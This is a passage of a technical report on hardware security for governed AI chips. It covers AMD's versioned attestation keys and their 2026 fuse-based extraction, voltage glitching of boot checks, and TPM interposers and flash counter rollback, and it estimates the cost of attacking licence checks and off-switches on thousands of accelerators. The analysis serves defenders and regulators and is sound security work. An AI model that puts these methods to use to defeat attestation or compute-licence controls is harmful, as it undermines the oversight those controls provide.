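They proposed mixing the firmware versions into the key. Read-only code on the die would combine the fused secret with the version of the secure processor's operating system and pass on only the result. The operating system would then combine that result with the version of the SEV firmware. Each pair of versions would have its own key, and no updatable code would have access to the fused secret.

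### How AMD derives the versioned key

AMD announced a similar design in a January 2020 white paper and introduced it in 2021 with Milan, the third generation of EPYC. The new key, called the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), is different for every chip and every firmware version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how the chip derives the key.

Each chip has a 256-bit root seed in its eFuses. At start-up, read-only code on the die puts the seed through a hash function *H*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. It then hashes the result, and so on. The seed for security version number *v* is

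S_v = H^(255−v)(root),

where the exponent is the number of times the code applies the hash. Newer versions need fewer hashes:

| Firmware version | Hashes from the root | Relation to the next version's seed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 251 | S₄ = H(S₅) |
| 3 | 252 | S₃ = H(S₄) |
| 2 | 253 | S₂ = H(S₃) |

An attacker who controls version 3 can hash S₃ once to get S₂, and then sign as version 2. To sign as version 4, the attacker would need to find the input that produced S₃, and there are 2^256 possibilities. The start-up code also has to lock the root seed and erase S₄ and everything above it before version 3 begins to run, because the attacker could get S₄ from any of them.

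The full key covers several pieces of firmware, including the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode (low-level instructions inside the main processor). Each has its own version number and chain of hashes, and the result of each chain feeds the next. The code adds a block of zeros to the input between chains. Without the zeros, bootloader 4 with SEV firmware 254 would need 251 + 1 = 252 hashes, as many as bootloader 3 with SEV firmware 255, so the two combinations would share a key.

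In the 2019 proposal, newer firmware could not derive older keys, but AMD deliberately allows this. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), a set of AMD slides, explains that a cloud company can report a lower version than the one it runs, because some customers may not be ready for the newer one. This is fairly harmless, since understating the version only makes a chip look less secure than it is.

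### What the verifier checks

The verifier relies on AMD to learn which public key belongs to which version. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), AMD's server creates a certificate on request for a given chip and set of version numbers. AMD must therefore be able to recompute the keys of every chip it has sold, so an attacker who got into that system could do far more damage than one who broke a single processor.

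With a report in hand, the verifier:

1. reads the chip's ID and the reported version numbers;
2. gets AMD's certificate for that chip at those versions;
3. checks that the certificate's chain of signatures leads back to AMD's root key;
4. checks the report's signature with the public key in the certificate;
5. compares the version numbers with the lowest ones it is willing to accept.

Old firmware that reports its version correctly passes the first four steps, so the verifier has to keep its minimum accepted version up to date. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum SEV firmware versions for one recent flaw: 29 on Milan, 28 on the fourth generation (Genoa) and 5 on the fifth (Turin). A customer who still accepts version 20 on Milan gets no benefit from the fix.

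The report also includes a "committed" version, which Powell defines as the chip's anti-rollback minimum. Petrie wanted chips with compute licences to report this number. The firmware fills it in, so a flawed release could misstate it.

### The 2026 attack on Milan

Shen and Qin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences extracted the root seed from a Milan processor, the EPYC 7413, using only software. Their attacker has full control of the server's software and can rewrite the firmware in its flash memory, for example through the baseboard management controller, but does not have to open the case.

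The attack starts with a flaw that AMD (2021) acknowledged in a bulletin that November and rated 6.9 out of 10. Some of Milan's firmware was encrypted, and AMD signed the encrypted file instead of the decrypted code. An attacker who tampered with the decryption key could therefore change the code that ran without changing the signed file. The key was protected by a secret that was the same in every Milan processor, so an attacker had to learn it only once. Shen and Qin report that finding a suitable false key takes a few minutes on average.

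AMD responded in 2021 by no longer shipping encrypted firmware and by raising the bootloader's version number. It couldn't fix the read-only code that decrypted the firmware, and Milan lets an owner go back to an older bootloader. An owner could therefore still take control of the secure processor, but only while running the oldest version. That version received only its own seed, so at this point the versioned keys still kept newer versions' seeds from the owner.

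The weak point was that the old firmware could write to the fuses holding the root seed. It could not read them, because the hardware blocks further reads once the start-up code has read the seed, and the block lasts until the power goes off. Shen and Qin confirmed that this lock works. The bootloader contains a function for burning fuses so that server makers can tie a processor to their own firmware, and an attacker who controls the bootloader can use it on other fuses too.

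The researchers found two ways to learn the root seed by burning the chip's fuses. The first makes the processor trust the attacker's signing key in place of AMD's. The processor then accepts the attacker's firmware as version 255, whose seed is the root seed. The second recovers the root seed one bit at a time. The attacker burns a bit, restarts the chip and checks whether its derived keys have changed. They change only if the bit was 0, because burning a bit that is already 1 has no effect. AMD had designed error checks for these fuses that could have prevented the second method, but had left them switched off.

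The second method leaves every bit of the seed at 1, so the chip can no longer derive its real keys, but the attacker has a copy of the original seed and can compute them on any computer. Both methods permanently alter the fuses. An inspector with physical access to the processor might be able to find the change, but a remote verifier would see only a valid signature.

Raising the minimum version does not help against someone with the root seed, who can sign as any version. According to one page of AMD's specification, AMD even offers certificates for unreleased versions so that customers can store them before an update, although another page lists such requests as errors. Revoking a compromised chip would also be awkward, because standard revocation lists identify certificates by serial number and AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero. AMD could stop issuing certificates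 for the chip, but those already issued are valid for seven years, and AMD would first have to find out that someone had extracted the seed.

### AMD's response and the processors affected

Shen and Qin reported the first stage to AMD on 6 January 2026 and the fuse attack on 8 April. On 29 April AMD replied that its internal expert did not believe "any action is necessary", because the fuse attack depended on the first stage, which used a flaw AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, covers only the first stage. AMD calls that stage "a legacy attack" that it mitigated in 2021 and that modern firmware prevents.

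*AMD SEV-SNP: A Confidential Computing Primer* (2026) attributes the episode to a chain of firmware flaws and finds no weakness in the key derivation itself. That is correct about the mathematics, but AMD's reply is less convincing because the owner chooses which firmware to run. The 2021 fix protected customers only as long as the old firmware could not reach the root seed, and the fuse attack removed that protection. AMD may be able to do little for processors it has already sold, since a firmware update cannot stop an owner from running earlier firmware.

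The evidence differs between generations:

| EPYC generation | Attestation key | Decryption flaw | Root seed extracted by this attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naples and Rome (first and second) | Fixed | No | Not applicable |
| Milan (third) | Versioned | Yes | Yes, on the EPYC 7413 |
| Genoa and Turin (fourth and fifth) | Versioned | No | Not shown |

Genoa and Turin also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first stage. Shen and Qin do not show whether these chips' fuses also lack write protection. If they do, another way of running code on the secure processor might be enough to reach the seed. The Threadripper PRO 5000WX workstation processors share Milan's flawed start-up code but have no versioned key to steal, so the danger is that someone tampers with a machine before its owner receives it.

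Before the fuse attack, another team had extracted the seed from Milan by disturbing the processor's voltage. That method requires physical access and is discussed in the next section.

### The forged microcode of 2025

Google researchers found a different problem with AMD's microcode. The read-only code that loads microcode updates did not check their signatures properly. According to 3DTested's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025), Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, AMD had a fix on 17 December, and the two companies disclosed it on 3 February 2025. The list of affected processors then covered the first four generations of EPYC.

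A signature check normally works on a hash of the file. AMD's loader used a weak hash, so an attacker could construct other microcode that passed as genuine. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needed administrator rights on the server, which a cloud company always has on its own machines.

The forged microcode was accepted because verification failed. An anti-rollback counter would not have stopped it, since the attacker could give it any version number. AMD's key derivation would not have exposed it either, because the key depends on the firmware's version number, not its contents. Shen and Qin discuss deriving the key from a hash of the contents instead, so that altered code would get the wrong key. Newer firmware could then no longer sign as an older version, and AMD could not issue several releases under one version number.

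Versioning did help with the repair, because AMD issued updates with higher version numbers and customers could insist on a version that fixed the flaw.

### Refusing old firmware or identifying it

Version-bound keys work only if the oldest firmware a chip will run cannot reach the root secret. AMD protected Milan's secret against reading, but write access was enough to recover it. A manufacturer could test for this before selling a chip by giving its testers full control of the earliest signed release and asking them to recover the secret. It would also have to assume that an attacker might compromise any later release, since they all remain available for as long as the chip works.

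A fuse counter makes this easier because flaws in releases below the minimum no longer matter. But each increase uses up fuses, while AMD's root seed supports all 256 version numbers without burning more fuses.

The main drawback of a counter is that it can stop owners from undoing a faulty update. Suppose new firmware crashes a few times a day on a cluster of 5,000 accelerators. If the update has raised the counter, the operator has to put up with the crashes or stop work until the manufacturer signs a corrected release. With version-bound keys, the operator can reinstall the previous firmware that night and lose only the ability to attest as the newer version. A regulator could allow for this by accepting the older version for a few weeks.

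AMD also lets an owner run a new SEV firmware release provisionally, keeping the minimum at the old version until the new one proves stable. The Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* describes the command that then raises the minimum, after which the owner can't return to the old version. A dishonest operator can keep the option to roll back by never giving that command. stack.watch's *AMD SEV Firmware Downgrade via Lock Bit Modification* (2026) describes a bug in this mechanism, published in February, that could let a privileged attacker downgrade the SEV firmware by changing a setting that should have been locked.

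For a governed chip, the choice depends on whether the owner needs anything from the verifier. SEV customers can withhold their data from a server with old firmware, which gives the cloud company a reason to update. Location checks could work similarly if the regulator treats a report from outdated firmware as a missed check and follows it up. A compute licence is harder to enforce this way, because an owner who has gone back to firmware without a licence check has no reason to request an attestation, so the chip itself has to block that firmware. A manufacturer could raise the counter only to block releases that let owners bypass the licence or reach the root secret, and use version-bound keys to identify the other releases. Owners could then still undo most faulty updates.

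## Voltage glitching against signature checks at boot

An anti-rollback counter and a version-bound key both depend on the start-up code carrying out its checks correctly. Fault injection, or glitching, means briefly disturbing a chip's voltage, clock or surroundings to cause an error that the attacker can use. If the error disrupts the right check, the chip runs the attacker's firmware, whatever its version number or signature.

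### How a voltage drop defeats a check

A processor works in steps set by its clock. During each step, signals pass through a chain of transistors and have to settle before the processor stores the result. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so a brief dip in the supply voltage can make some signals arrive late, and the processor then stores a wrong value. A deep dip crashes the chip and a slight one has no effect, but a dip in between may corrupt a single number or instruction while the processor keeps running.

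A signature check ends with a branch, an instruction that jumps to an error routine if the signature is bad. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) show in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* that if a glitch makes the processor skip that branch, it continues to the next instruction, which starts the firmware, even though it may have correctly found that the signature was bad. A slightly earlier glitch could corrupt the result of the check.

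Attackers can't control the error precisely, so they automate the attempts. A small rig restarts the chip, waits for a set time, drops the voltage, checks for signs of success and repeats. The speed of the attempts matters as much as their success rate. Bittner and colleagues note that a glitch that works 1% of the time at hundreds of tries per second is better than one that works 10% of the time at three tries per second.

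The most valuable target is the code in read-only memory (ROM) that checks the first signature. All later checks depend on it, and the manufacturer can't replace it once the chip has left the factory. Some chips can correct small parts of their ROM through fuses, but a glitch can make the check fail even when the code has no bugs, by causing the processor to misread it.

### AMD's secure processor

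*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) applies this method to the first three generations of AMD's EPYC server processors. The secure processor's ROM reads a public key from flash memory and compares the key's hash with hashes stored in the ROM. If one matches, it uses the key to check the next piece of firmware. The researchers put their own key in flash memory, signed their own firmware with it, and dropped the voltage during the comparison. Once the processor accepted this key, it accepted their firmware without another glitch.

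Each try took 3.14 seconds, mostly because the motherboard needed about three seconds between resets. After the researchers had narrowed down the timing for each processor, they got these results:

| Processor | Successes and tries | Success rate | Average time per success at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7281 (Naples) | 36 in 18,309 | 0.197% | 27 minutes |
| EPYC 7272 (Rome) | 6 in 3,467 | 0.173% | 30 minutes |
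| EPYC 72F3 (Milan) | 6 in 4,653 | 0.129% | 41 minutes |

The paper gives somewhat different average waits, 13.5 minutes for Naples and 46.5 for Milan, and reports that the successes came unevenly. Two of the three rates are also rough because they are based on only six successes.

The equipment cost about $42. Preparing the Milan system took less than four hours, including the search for the right timing, and the rig then ran by itself. It was small enough to fit inside a server.

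The attack also defeated the versioned keys described in the previous section. The researchers labelled their firmware as version 255, so the ROM gave it the root seed and they could forge attestations for any version. An attacker could do this on a single purchased processor and use its key against customers elsewhere, without touching the servers that hold their data. AMD acknowledged the findings but declined to make an official statement.

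Buhren and Krachenfels propose deriving a key from a hash of the firmware, a remedy Shen and Qin also discuss. Such a key would protect attestation but do little for a compute licence.

### Nvidia's Tegra X2

Nvidia's Tegra X2 is a processor for cars and other devices, and Tesla and Mercedes have both used it. Bittner and colleagues attacked a loader in its ROM rather than its signature check. Nvidia uses the loader for testing, and it runs any code sent to it over a serial connection without checking for a signature. Fuses switch the loader off in the chips that Nvidia sells, but the start-up code has to read those fuses and branch on the result, so one wrong branch opens the loader.

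The first two successes came about eight hours into an automated search for the right moment. With the timing narrowed down, the researchers could open the loader in less than ten seconds, and usually in less than two. At that speed, an implant hidden in the device could repeat the glitch at every start without a noticeable delay, as commercial implants for the Nintendo Switch console had already done. The researchers describe their equipment as cheap and readily available but don't give a price.

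The attack let the researchers run code with the highest privileges, copy the whole ROM and extract the keys that decrypt software loaded later in start-up. The ROM probably also contains up to 63 keys, one for each of Nvidia's customers, that protect secrets on their way to the factory. Nvidia can't change these keys in existing chips.

Nvidia reproduced the attack and confirmed that it worked on the X2 and earlier Tegra chips. It told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. Even a perfect defence of the signature check would not have protected the X2, because the attack bypassed that check. A governed chip will need factory test functions too, so a regulator should ask how the chip turns them off and whether a single error can turn them back on.

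### Defences and the Raspberry Pi contest

Programmers can make glitches harder to exploit. The code can repeat an important check, so that one error isn't enough, and wait for a random time beforehand, so that the attacker doesn't know when to trigger the glitch. It can also represent "valid" and "invalid" by two long patterns that differ in many bits, instead of by 1 and 0, which differ in only one. A counter can confirm that the program has gone through every step. In hardware, designers can add sensors that reset the chip when they detect an abnormal voltage, or a second processor that checks the first.

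Raspberry Pi put most of these defences into the RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar. The chip has four glitch detectors and a redundancy coprocessor that checks the order of steps, compares duplicate values and adds random delays. In August 2024 the company offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory. Nobody succeeded within the month allowed, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four successful entries, all needing physical access, and a fifth attack by Hextree, a firm it had hired to test the chip.

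The detectors made ordinary voltage glitches much harder. In *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* (2025), the security firm IOActive ran a simple counting loop on the chip and tried to disrupt it. With the detectors off, up to 14% of tries succeeded. At the two lowest sensitivity settings, the detectors caught nothing. At the highest, only about one try in 625,000 disrupted the loop without setting off a detector. At 30 tries per second, this still took less than six hours on average. But IOActive had full control of the chip, and the loop repeated the vulnerable instruction every few clock cycles, so the firm expects that a real attack of this kind could take months.

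The contest entrants avoided those odds by finding places where the detectors worked badly or not at all. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Security through Transparency*, explain that Raspberry Pi had calibrated the detectors for the chip's normal 150 MHz clock, but the code that handles USB connections at start-up runs from a slower one. Muench glitched that code. It checked incoming reboot commands carefully, but a later function assumed its inputs were already safe. Skipping one instruction there made the chip start unsigned code.

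Cullen interrupted the power to the one-time-programmable memory, which has a supply pin that the detectors don't monitor. As another defence, the chip read a known value, 0x333333, alongside each security setting to confirm that the memory was working. When the power failed just after one of these test reads, the memory kept returning 0x333333 in place of the real settings. The chip interpreted that value as a setting that allowed debugging, which let Cullen read out the secret. A different test value might have prevented this.

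Two other attacks affected only a small part of the chip, so the detectors elsewhere on it didn't trigger. Hextree used electromagnetic pulses to make the chip skip two instructions in the code that locks its memory. This worked fairly reliably, even though both pulses had to be precisely timed. Hextree also found that an attacker can measure the coprocessor's random delays from outside the chip. Courdesses ground away part of the package and fired a laser at the die. The chip then calculated the hash of a validly signed file but ran Courdesses's unsigned one.

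Raspberry Pi admitted that it had overestimated the effectiveness of its detectors, the difficulty of causing several faults and the cost of laser attacks. Laser equipment has become much cheaper. Commercial systems cost up to $150,000, but Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking* describes plans for a device that costs about $500 to build.

Raspberry Pi fixed the ROM flaws in a new version of the chip, according to its *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*. By then it had sold more than half a million Pico 2 boards, which use the RP2350. Owners of the older chips can block two of the attacks by turning off features, but an owner who wants to break into the chip has no reason to do so.

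Manufacturers can also try to keep attackers away from the power supply. After the Tegra attack, Nvidia suggested covering sensitive parts of the board with tough epoxy or metal shields, but Bittner and colleagues point out that an attacker could move the chip to a custom board. Manufacturers can encrypt or sign the commands sent to the voltage regulator, but an attacker can replace the regulator. Building the regulator into the chip would prevent that replacement but would not protect against electromagnetic pulses.

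### The Xbox One

Microsoft designed the Xbox One, released in 2013, to resist tampering by its owners. According to TechSpot, its engineers still called it "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced" years later. Its ROM held the only critical code that Microsoft couldn't update. The abstract for *Hacking the Xbox One*, a 2026 talk at the RE//verse conference, lists random pauses, redundant checks and anti-glitching hardware among the console's defences.

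Security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a successful attack on this ROM at the conference in early 2026. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes the two voltage glitches the attack requires. The first makes the security processor skip the code that turns on memory protection. The second disrupts the copying of data from the flash memory, so that the processor jumps into data the attacker has put there. The jump happens before the processor checks a signature, and it gives the attacker control of everything that starts afterwards.

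Each glitch works about 1% of the time, so both work in about one try in 10,000. Gaasedelen needed millions of runs to find the right timing, and had to infer what the processor was doing from its power use and other outside signals. The accounts of the talk don't say how much the equipment cost or how long each try took. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) reports Gaasedelen's statement that Microsoft can't patch the flaw. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* notes that the attack works only on the original model.

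An AI accelerator is unlikely to stay useful for twelve years, so a governed chip that resisted attack for that long would have done its job. But the Xbox's attackers were mostly hobbyists and sellers of modified consoles, while a company or state with thousands of restricted accelerators could hire a team and give it a laboratory.

### The cost of glitching 10,000 chips

Suppose a glitch has a 0.1% chance of success and each try takes four seconds, which is close to the AMD results. If *p* is the chance of success and *t* the time per try, one successful start takes on average

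t/p = 4 seconds ÷ 0.001 = 4,000 seconds ≈ 67 minutes.

About one start in twenty takes more than 3.3 hours. Starting 10,000 chips takes about 11,000 rig-hours, so 100 rigs could do it in less than five days. Labour would probably cost more than the rigs. If a technician needs four hours to prepare each chip, 10,000 chips take 40,000 hours, or about 20 person-years. At $50 per hour, this comes to $200 per chip, which is small compared with the price of an accelerator.

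The odds get much worse if the attacker needs two independent faults in the same start, because the chances multiply. With 0.1% for each, the combined chance is one in a million:

| Chance per try | Basis | Average time for one start | 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | One fault at 0.1% | 67 minutes | 11,000 rig-hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | Two faults at 1%, as on the Xbox One | 11 hours | 111,000 rig-hours |
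| 1 in 625,000 | IOActive's best rate with the detectors at their highest setting | 29 days | 6.9 million rig-hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Two faults at 0.1% | 46 days | 11 million rig-hours |

All four rows assume that each try takes four seconds, that the attacker already knows the right timing, and that the faults are independent. If a chip performs the same check twice in a row, the faults might not be independent, because one longer voltage dip might defeat both checks.

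These figures matter most when the effect of a glitch disappears at the next restart. If a chip restarted every nine days and each start took 67 minutes, it would lose only about 0.5% of its time to starting, and the attacker could leave a $42 rig attached to repeat the glitch. If each start took 46 days, the chip would spend most of its time starting.

Even the 46-day attack may be worthwhile if one success produces a lasting change. For example, the attacker's code might burn a fuse that makes the chip trust a different key. That wait is only 2.5% of a five-year life. The attacker could also attach a rig to each of the 10,000 chips and run them all at once, which would take about $420,000 of equipment at the prices in the AMD attack. Half the chips would be compromised after about 32 days, although one in twenty would take more than 139. Manufacturers can therefore gain a lot by preventing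 code that runs early in start-up from permanently changing what the chip trusts.

If all chips share a secret, the attack takes even less effort overall, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. The effort then hardly depends on the number of chips, so an attacker may be able to justify months of work on a single one. The next section covers a flash chip that leaked its key under glitching. What an attacker gains from a shared key depends on the key's purpose. A key that decrypts firmware lets an attacker study the code but not sign a new version, while a shared attestation key would let an attacker pass off any device as any chip.

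One successful glitch can also help attackers compromise other chips, even when the chips share no secret. Researchers glitched the Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch, to copy its ROM, then found a bug in the copied code that let them run unsigned software. Anyone with an affected console could use the bug without glitching equipment.

### Glitching and data-centre GPUs

None of these experiments was on a data-centre GPU, so they don't give a success rate for an H100. The lack of a published result for the H100 is only weak evidence that it is secure, because a group that wanted to use restricted chips would have no reason to publish its method.

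Nvidia's post about the H100's confidential computing mode lists "fault injection countermeasures" among the security features added with its Turing and Ampere GPUs, the generations before Hopper. The post doesn't describe them or give test results. Nvidia has also patented a detector in which circuits on one power supply monitor the voltage of another, but the patent doesn't show that any Nvidia GPU uses it. Given the RP2350 results, it would be useful to know which supplies and clock speeds any detectors cover, and how many glitches they miss.

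Large chips are harder to protect in some ways. Bittner and colleagues mention that these chips have many power supplies and consume a lot of power. An accelerator's power use also changes sharply as it works, so a very sensitive detector could cause false alarms, and a manufacturer might make it less sensitive to avoid them. Attackers also have to find the right supply among many and deliver a sharp voltage dip to a chip that draws hundreds of watts. However, the security processor runs before the rest of the GPU is busy, which may make both glitching and detection easier.

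Each H100 has its own identity key, so an attacker who extracts one can impersonate only that GPU. Nvidia can revoke the key's certificate if it learns of the theft. It could also let outsiders test its start-up code, as Raspberry Pi did. The designers of Caliptra, an open root of trust covered later, have made such testing possible for their own code.

Petrie's 2025 off-switch, designed to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, extends the idea of repeated checks: an attacker would have to glitch thousands of separate licence circuits on each chip. The circuits would run their checks at random times so that one voltage dip couldn't defeat them all, and a detector could cancel the remaining allowance on sensing a glitch. The odds of unlocking a whole chip at once would be negligible if the circuits' errors were independent, but the errors could be related because the circuits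 share a power supply and many would have the same design. Testers would need to measure how closely the errors are related on a real chip before a regulator could rely on the off-switch.

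## Interposers on the wires to security chips, counters and memory

An attacker can glitch a chip so that it carries out a check incorrectly, or let the chip work normally and tamper with what it receives. When a designer splits a security function between two chips, each relies on messages from the other, and those messages cross the circuit board on copper tracks that anyone with physical access to the board can reach. If a single die performed the whole function, the attacker would have to get inside the chip's package.

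An interposer on those wires allows four kinds of attack:

| Attack | What the interposer does | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Listening | Copies the messages | Encryption |
| Altering | Changes messages, or sends new or old ones | A code on each message that only the real sender can compute, and that is different every time |
| Suppressing | Drops a message and fakes the acknowledgement | An acknowledgement that the attacker can't forge |
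| Relaying | Passes a question to a genuine chip elsewhere and returns its answer | Tying the answer to the machine that uses it |

Encryption alone does little against suppressing and relaying, because an interposer can drop or forward a message without being able to read it.

### Disk keys on the wires of a TPM

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security processor that protects a computer's keys and records which software the computer has started. A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard, and a set of wires called a bus connects it to the main processor.

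BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, can use the TPM to protect the disk's key. In the simplest setup, the user types nothing, and the TPM sends the key across the bus if its record of the start-up software is as expected. If that message isn't encrypted, a thief can switch on a stolen laptop and read the key from the wires. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 account by Denis Andzakovic of extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM. It also mentions attacks that reset the TPM. A reset wipes the TPM's record, so an attacker can start different software, send the TPM the entries for a normal start-up, and obtain the key.

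TPMs that follow the current standard can encrypt the secret parts of their messages. To set up an encrypted session, the main processor can choose a random secret and encrypt it with the TPM's public key. This defeats an attacker who only listens. But if the processor accepts whatever public key arrives over the bus, an interposer can supply its own, decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again for the real TPM. The processor therefore needs a copy of the TPM's public key made before the attacker had access to the board. Even then, encryption doesn't protect the reset pin, because the pin responds to a voltage rather than a message.

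A start-up PIN helps against thieves, because the TPM doesn't release the disk key without it. It would not help with a governed chip, because the chip's owner would know the PIN.

### Replacing the security chip

An attacker can also remove the security chip and fit another. This doesn't unlock a disk encrypted with BitLocker, because the new TPM can't recover the disk's key. It works much better against a chip that gives permission, such as one that lets an accelerator start once its firmware has passed a check, because the attacker only needs a replacement that always gives permission. On an H100, replacing the external root of trust would not be enough to run altered firmware, because the GPU itself rechecks the first piece of firmware.

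Pairing keys defend against such replacements. In the factory, the manufacturer gives the accelerator and the security chip a shared secret key. At each start-up, the accelerator sends the security chip a random number, and the security chip returns a code computed from that number and the key. A replacement chip can't compute the code. However, an attacker could leave the original chip connected, relay only the random numbers to it, and let the replacement handle everything else. The chips therefore have to use the key to authenticate every important message, including the permission to start.

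Pairing also makes repairs harder. While Werling and colleagues were testing a Framework Laptop 13, a faulty supply voltage destroyed its flash chip, which the factory had paired with the Intel processor. They could have soldered on a new flash chip, but the processor would not accept a different key, so the board was useless. Framework, a company known for repairable laptops, told them its repair process only allowed replacing the whole board.

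### How a replay-protected counter works

Many computers now use a firmware TPM, which runs on a security processor inside the main chip, so its messages no longer cross the circuit board. The TPM still has to keep some data when the power is off, such as the number of wrong PINs entered, and it stores this data in the flash memory beside the chip. The security processor encrypts the data and can detect any change to it, but an attacker could save a copy and put it back later, which would erase the record of any wrong PINs entered in between.

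To prevent this, some flash chips contain a replay-protected monotonic counter (RPMC), a number that the flash chip should only ever increase. JEDEC, a standards body for memory chips, published the specification in 2021, based on a 2013 Intel document. It works roughly as follows:

1. The processor writes a root key into the flash chip once, normally in the factory, and keeps a copy.
2. At start-up the processor sends four bytes of "key data". Both chips combine these with the root key to compute a session key.
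3. To read the counter, the processor sends a 12-byte tag, which should be random. The flash chip returns the tag and the counter's value, with a code computed from them and the session key.
4. When the TPM's state changes, the processor saves the new state and sends a command to increase the counter by one. This command carries a code too.
5. At the next start-up, the processor compares the counter with a number inside the saved state. An old copy contains a lower number, so the processor rejects it.

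The specification calls the code in step 3 a signature, but both chips use the same key to compute it. Anyone who gets the session key can therefore forge counter readings. The flash chip's acknowledgement in step 4 has no such code, so an interposer can forge it without a key. The processor has to read the counter again to be sure that it has gone up.

### The leaked key and the missing check

Werling and colleagues tested flash chips from three manufacturers and found that those from Winbond, which has over a quarter of the market for this type of flash, leaked the session key. They glitched the chip while it was computing the key in step 2, and it returned the key in an ordinary status message, even though they did not know the root key. They suspect that Winbond's chips use the same small piece of memory for the calculation and for status messages, and that the glitch stops the chip from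 clearing it. With the right timing, the attack takes about a second.

Intel's processors send the same key data at every start-up, so the session key stays the same when it should be replaced. After one glitch, the attacker can forge counter readings on that computer indefinitely.

AMD's processors have a different flaw, which can be exploited with any manufacturer's flash chip. They don't reread the counter after sending the command to increase it. The researchers' interposer disconnected the flash chip partway through the command and then sent the processor a false success response. The counter did not change, so a saved copy of the TPM's state still matched it.

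The interposer was built around a Raspberry Pi Pico 2 W, a board that costs about $5. To install it, the researchers had to move the flash chip from the motherboard to a socket on the interposer.

They also tried a simpler attack on nine computers, writing an old copy of the flash memory back without an interposer:

| Computers | Counter in the flash chip | Old copy without an interposer | Rollback with an interposer |
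|---|---|---|---|
| HP OmniBook 3 and Lenovo IdeaPad 5 Pro (AMD) | Yes | Rejected | Worked on the HP |
| Framework Laptop 13 and Lenovo ThinkPad T15 (Intel) | Yes | Rejected | Worked on the Framework |
| Intel NUC, MSI B760M desktop and Acer Aspire 14 (Intel) | No | Rejected | Not shown |
| ASUS B450 and MSI B850 desktops (AMD) | No | Accepted | Not needed |

The Intel computers without a flash counter probably use Intel's own timer-based counter, so the newer method may have made Intel's protection worse. The two AMD desktops appear to have no protection against rollback. They are several generations apart, but two machines are too few to establish that all AMD computers without a flash counter lack this protection.

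### From 69 days to 40 hours

Windows Hello, the login system in Windows, accepts PINs as short as four digits. Microsoft's documentation says that the TPM allows 32 wrong attempts and then one more every ten minutes. Ignoring the first 32, trying every four-digit PIN takes

10,000 × 10 minutes = 100,000 minutes ≈ 69 days.

The researchers attacked the HP laptop with a device that typed PINs and read the screen. Windows demanded a restart after every five attempts, and during each restart the interposer restored the old TPM state. The setup made 236 attempts in 57 minutes, not counting 22 minutes spent fixing a stuck script, or 4.14 per minute. At that rate, every four-digit PIN takes

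10,000 ÷ 4.14 per minute ≈ 2,415 minutes ≈ 40 hours.

BitLocker can also require a PIN before Windows starts, with six digits by default. It adds no limit of its own, so the attacker gets all 32 of the TPM's attempts between restarts. On the Framework laptop, the researchers used the leaked Winbond key and made 236 attempts in just under seven minutes, or 34.1 per minute:

| | Calculation | Time to try every six-digit PIN |
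|---|---|---|
| With the TPM's limit | 1,000,000 × 10 minutes | 19 years |
| With rollback | 1,000,000 ÷ 34.1 per minute | 20 days |

These are worst-case times, and the average would be half as long. They are also extrapolations, because in both demonstrations the researchers started at most a few hundred PINs below the right one. But both laptops made users wait two hours per attempt, not ten minutes. At that rate, the full searches would have taken 833 days and 228 years without the attack, so the headline figures understate how much time it saved.

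### The manufacturers' responses

By mid-November 2026, no manufacturer had committed to fixing either serious flaw. Winbond had known since January 2025 that its chips were vulnerable to glitching, and learned in April 2026 that they leaked the key. It said its engineers were evaluating the problem and might revise the silicon. AMD learned of the missing check in February 2026 and passed the report to an internal review, but gave no technical assessment. The researchers told AMD about the unprotected desktops only in November.

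Intel rejected the report about its constant key data but reopened the case in September. It now calls the problem a weakness, not a vulnerability, because an attacker can exploit it only after a flash chip has leaked a key. The researchers agree with that description. Microsoft rated the Windows Hello attack as moderate and promised to raise the recommended minimum PIN length to six digits, which would lengthen the PIN search from 40 hours to 168 days. It is handling the BitLocker attack separately.

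AMD could fix its flaw with a firmware update that reads the counter after each increase. Werling and colleagues point out that the update must also prevent rollback to the flawed version. Fixing Winbond's flaw requires new hardware. Until then, Intel might be able to return to its older protection on computers with Winbond flash.

### What this means for compute licences

Petrie's firmware design would record used compute licences in a chip's few spare eFuses. A flash counter can count to about 4.3 billion, so a manufacturer might prefer to keep the record in external flash, protected by such a counter. Nobody has tried the attack on an accelerator, but it should work if the chip or its flash had either flaw. The owner would save the flash contents before using a licence, run the chip until the licence expired, and then restore the old contents while the interposer hid the change in the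 counter.

The owner would also need far fewer rollbacks than someone guessing a PIN. An owner with an 18-day licence would need about 100 rollbacks in five years, while the Windows Hello attack needs up to 2,000 at five attempts per restart. The interposer could stay on the board, and its parts would cost almost nothing compared with the accelerator, but a technician would have to fit one to each board.

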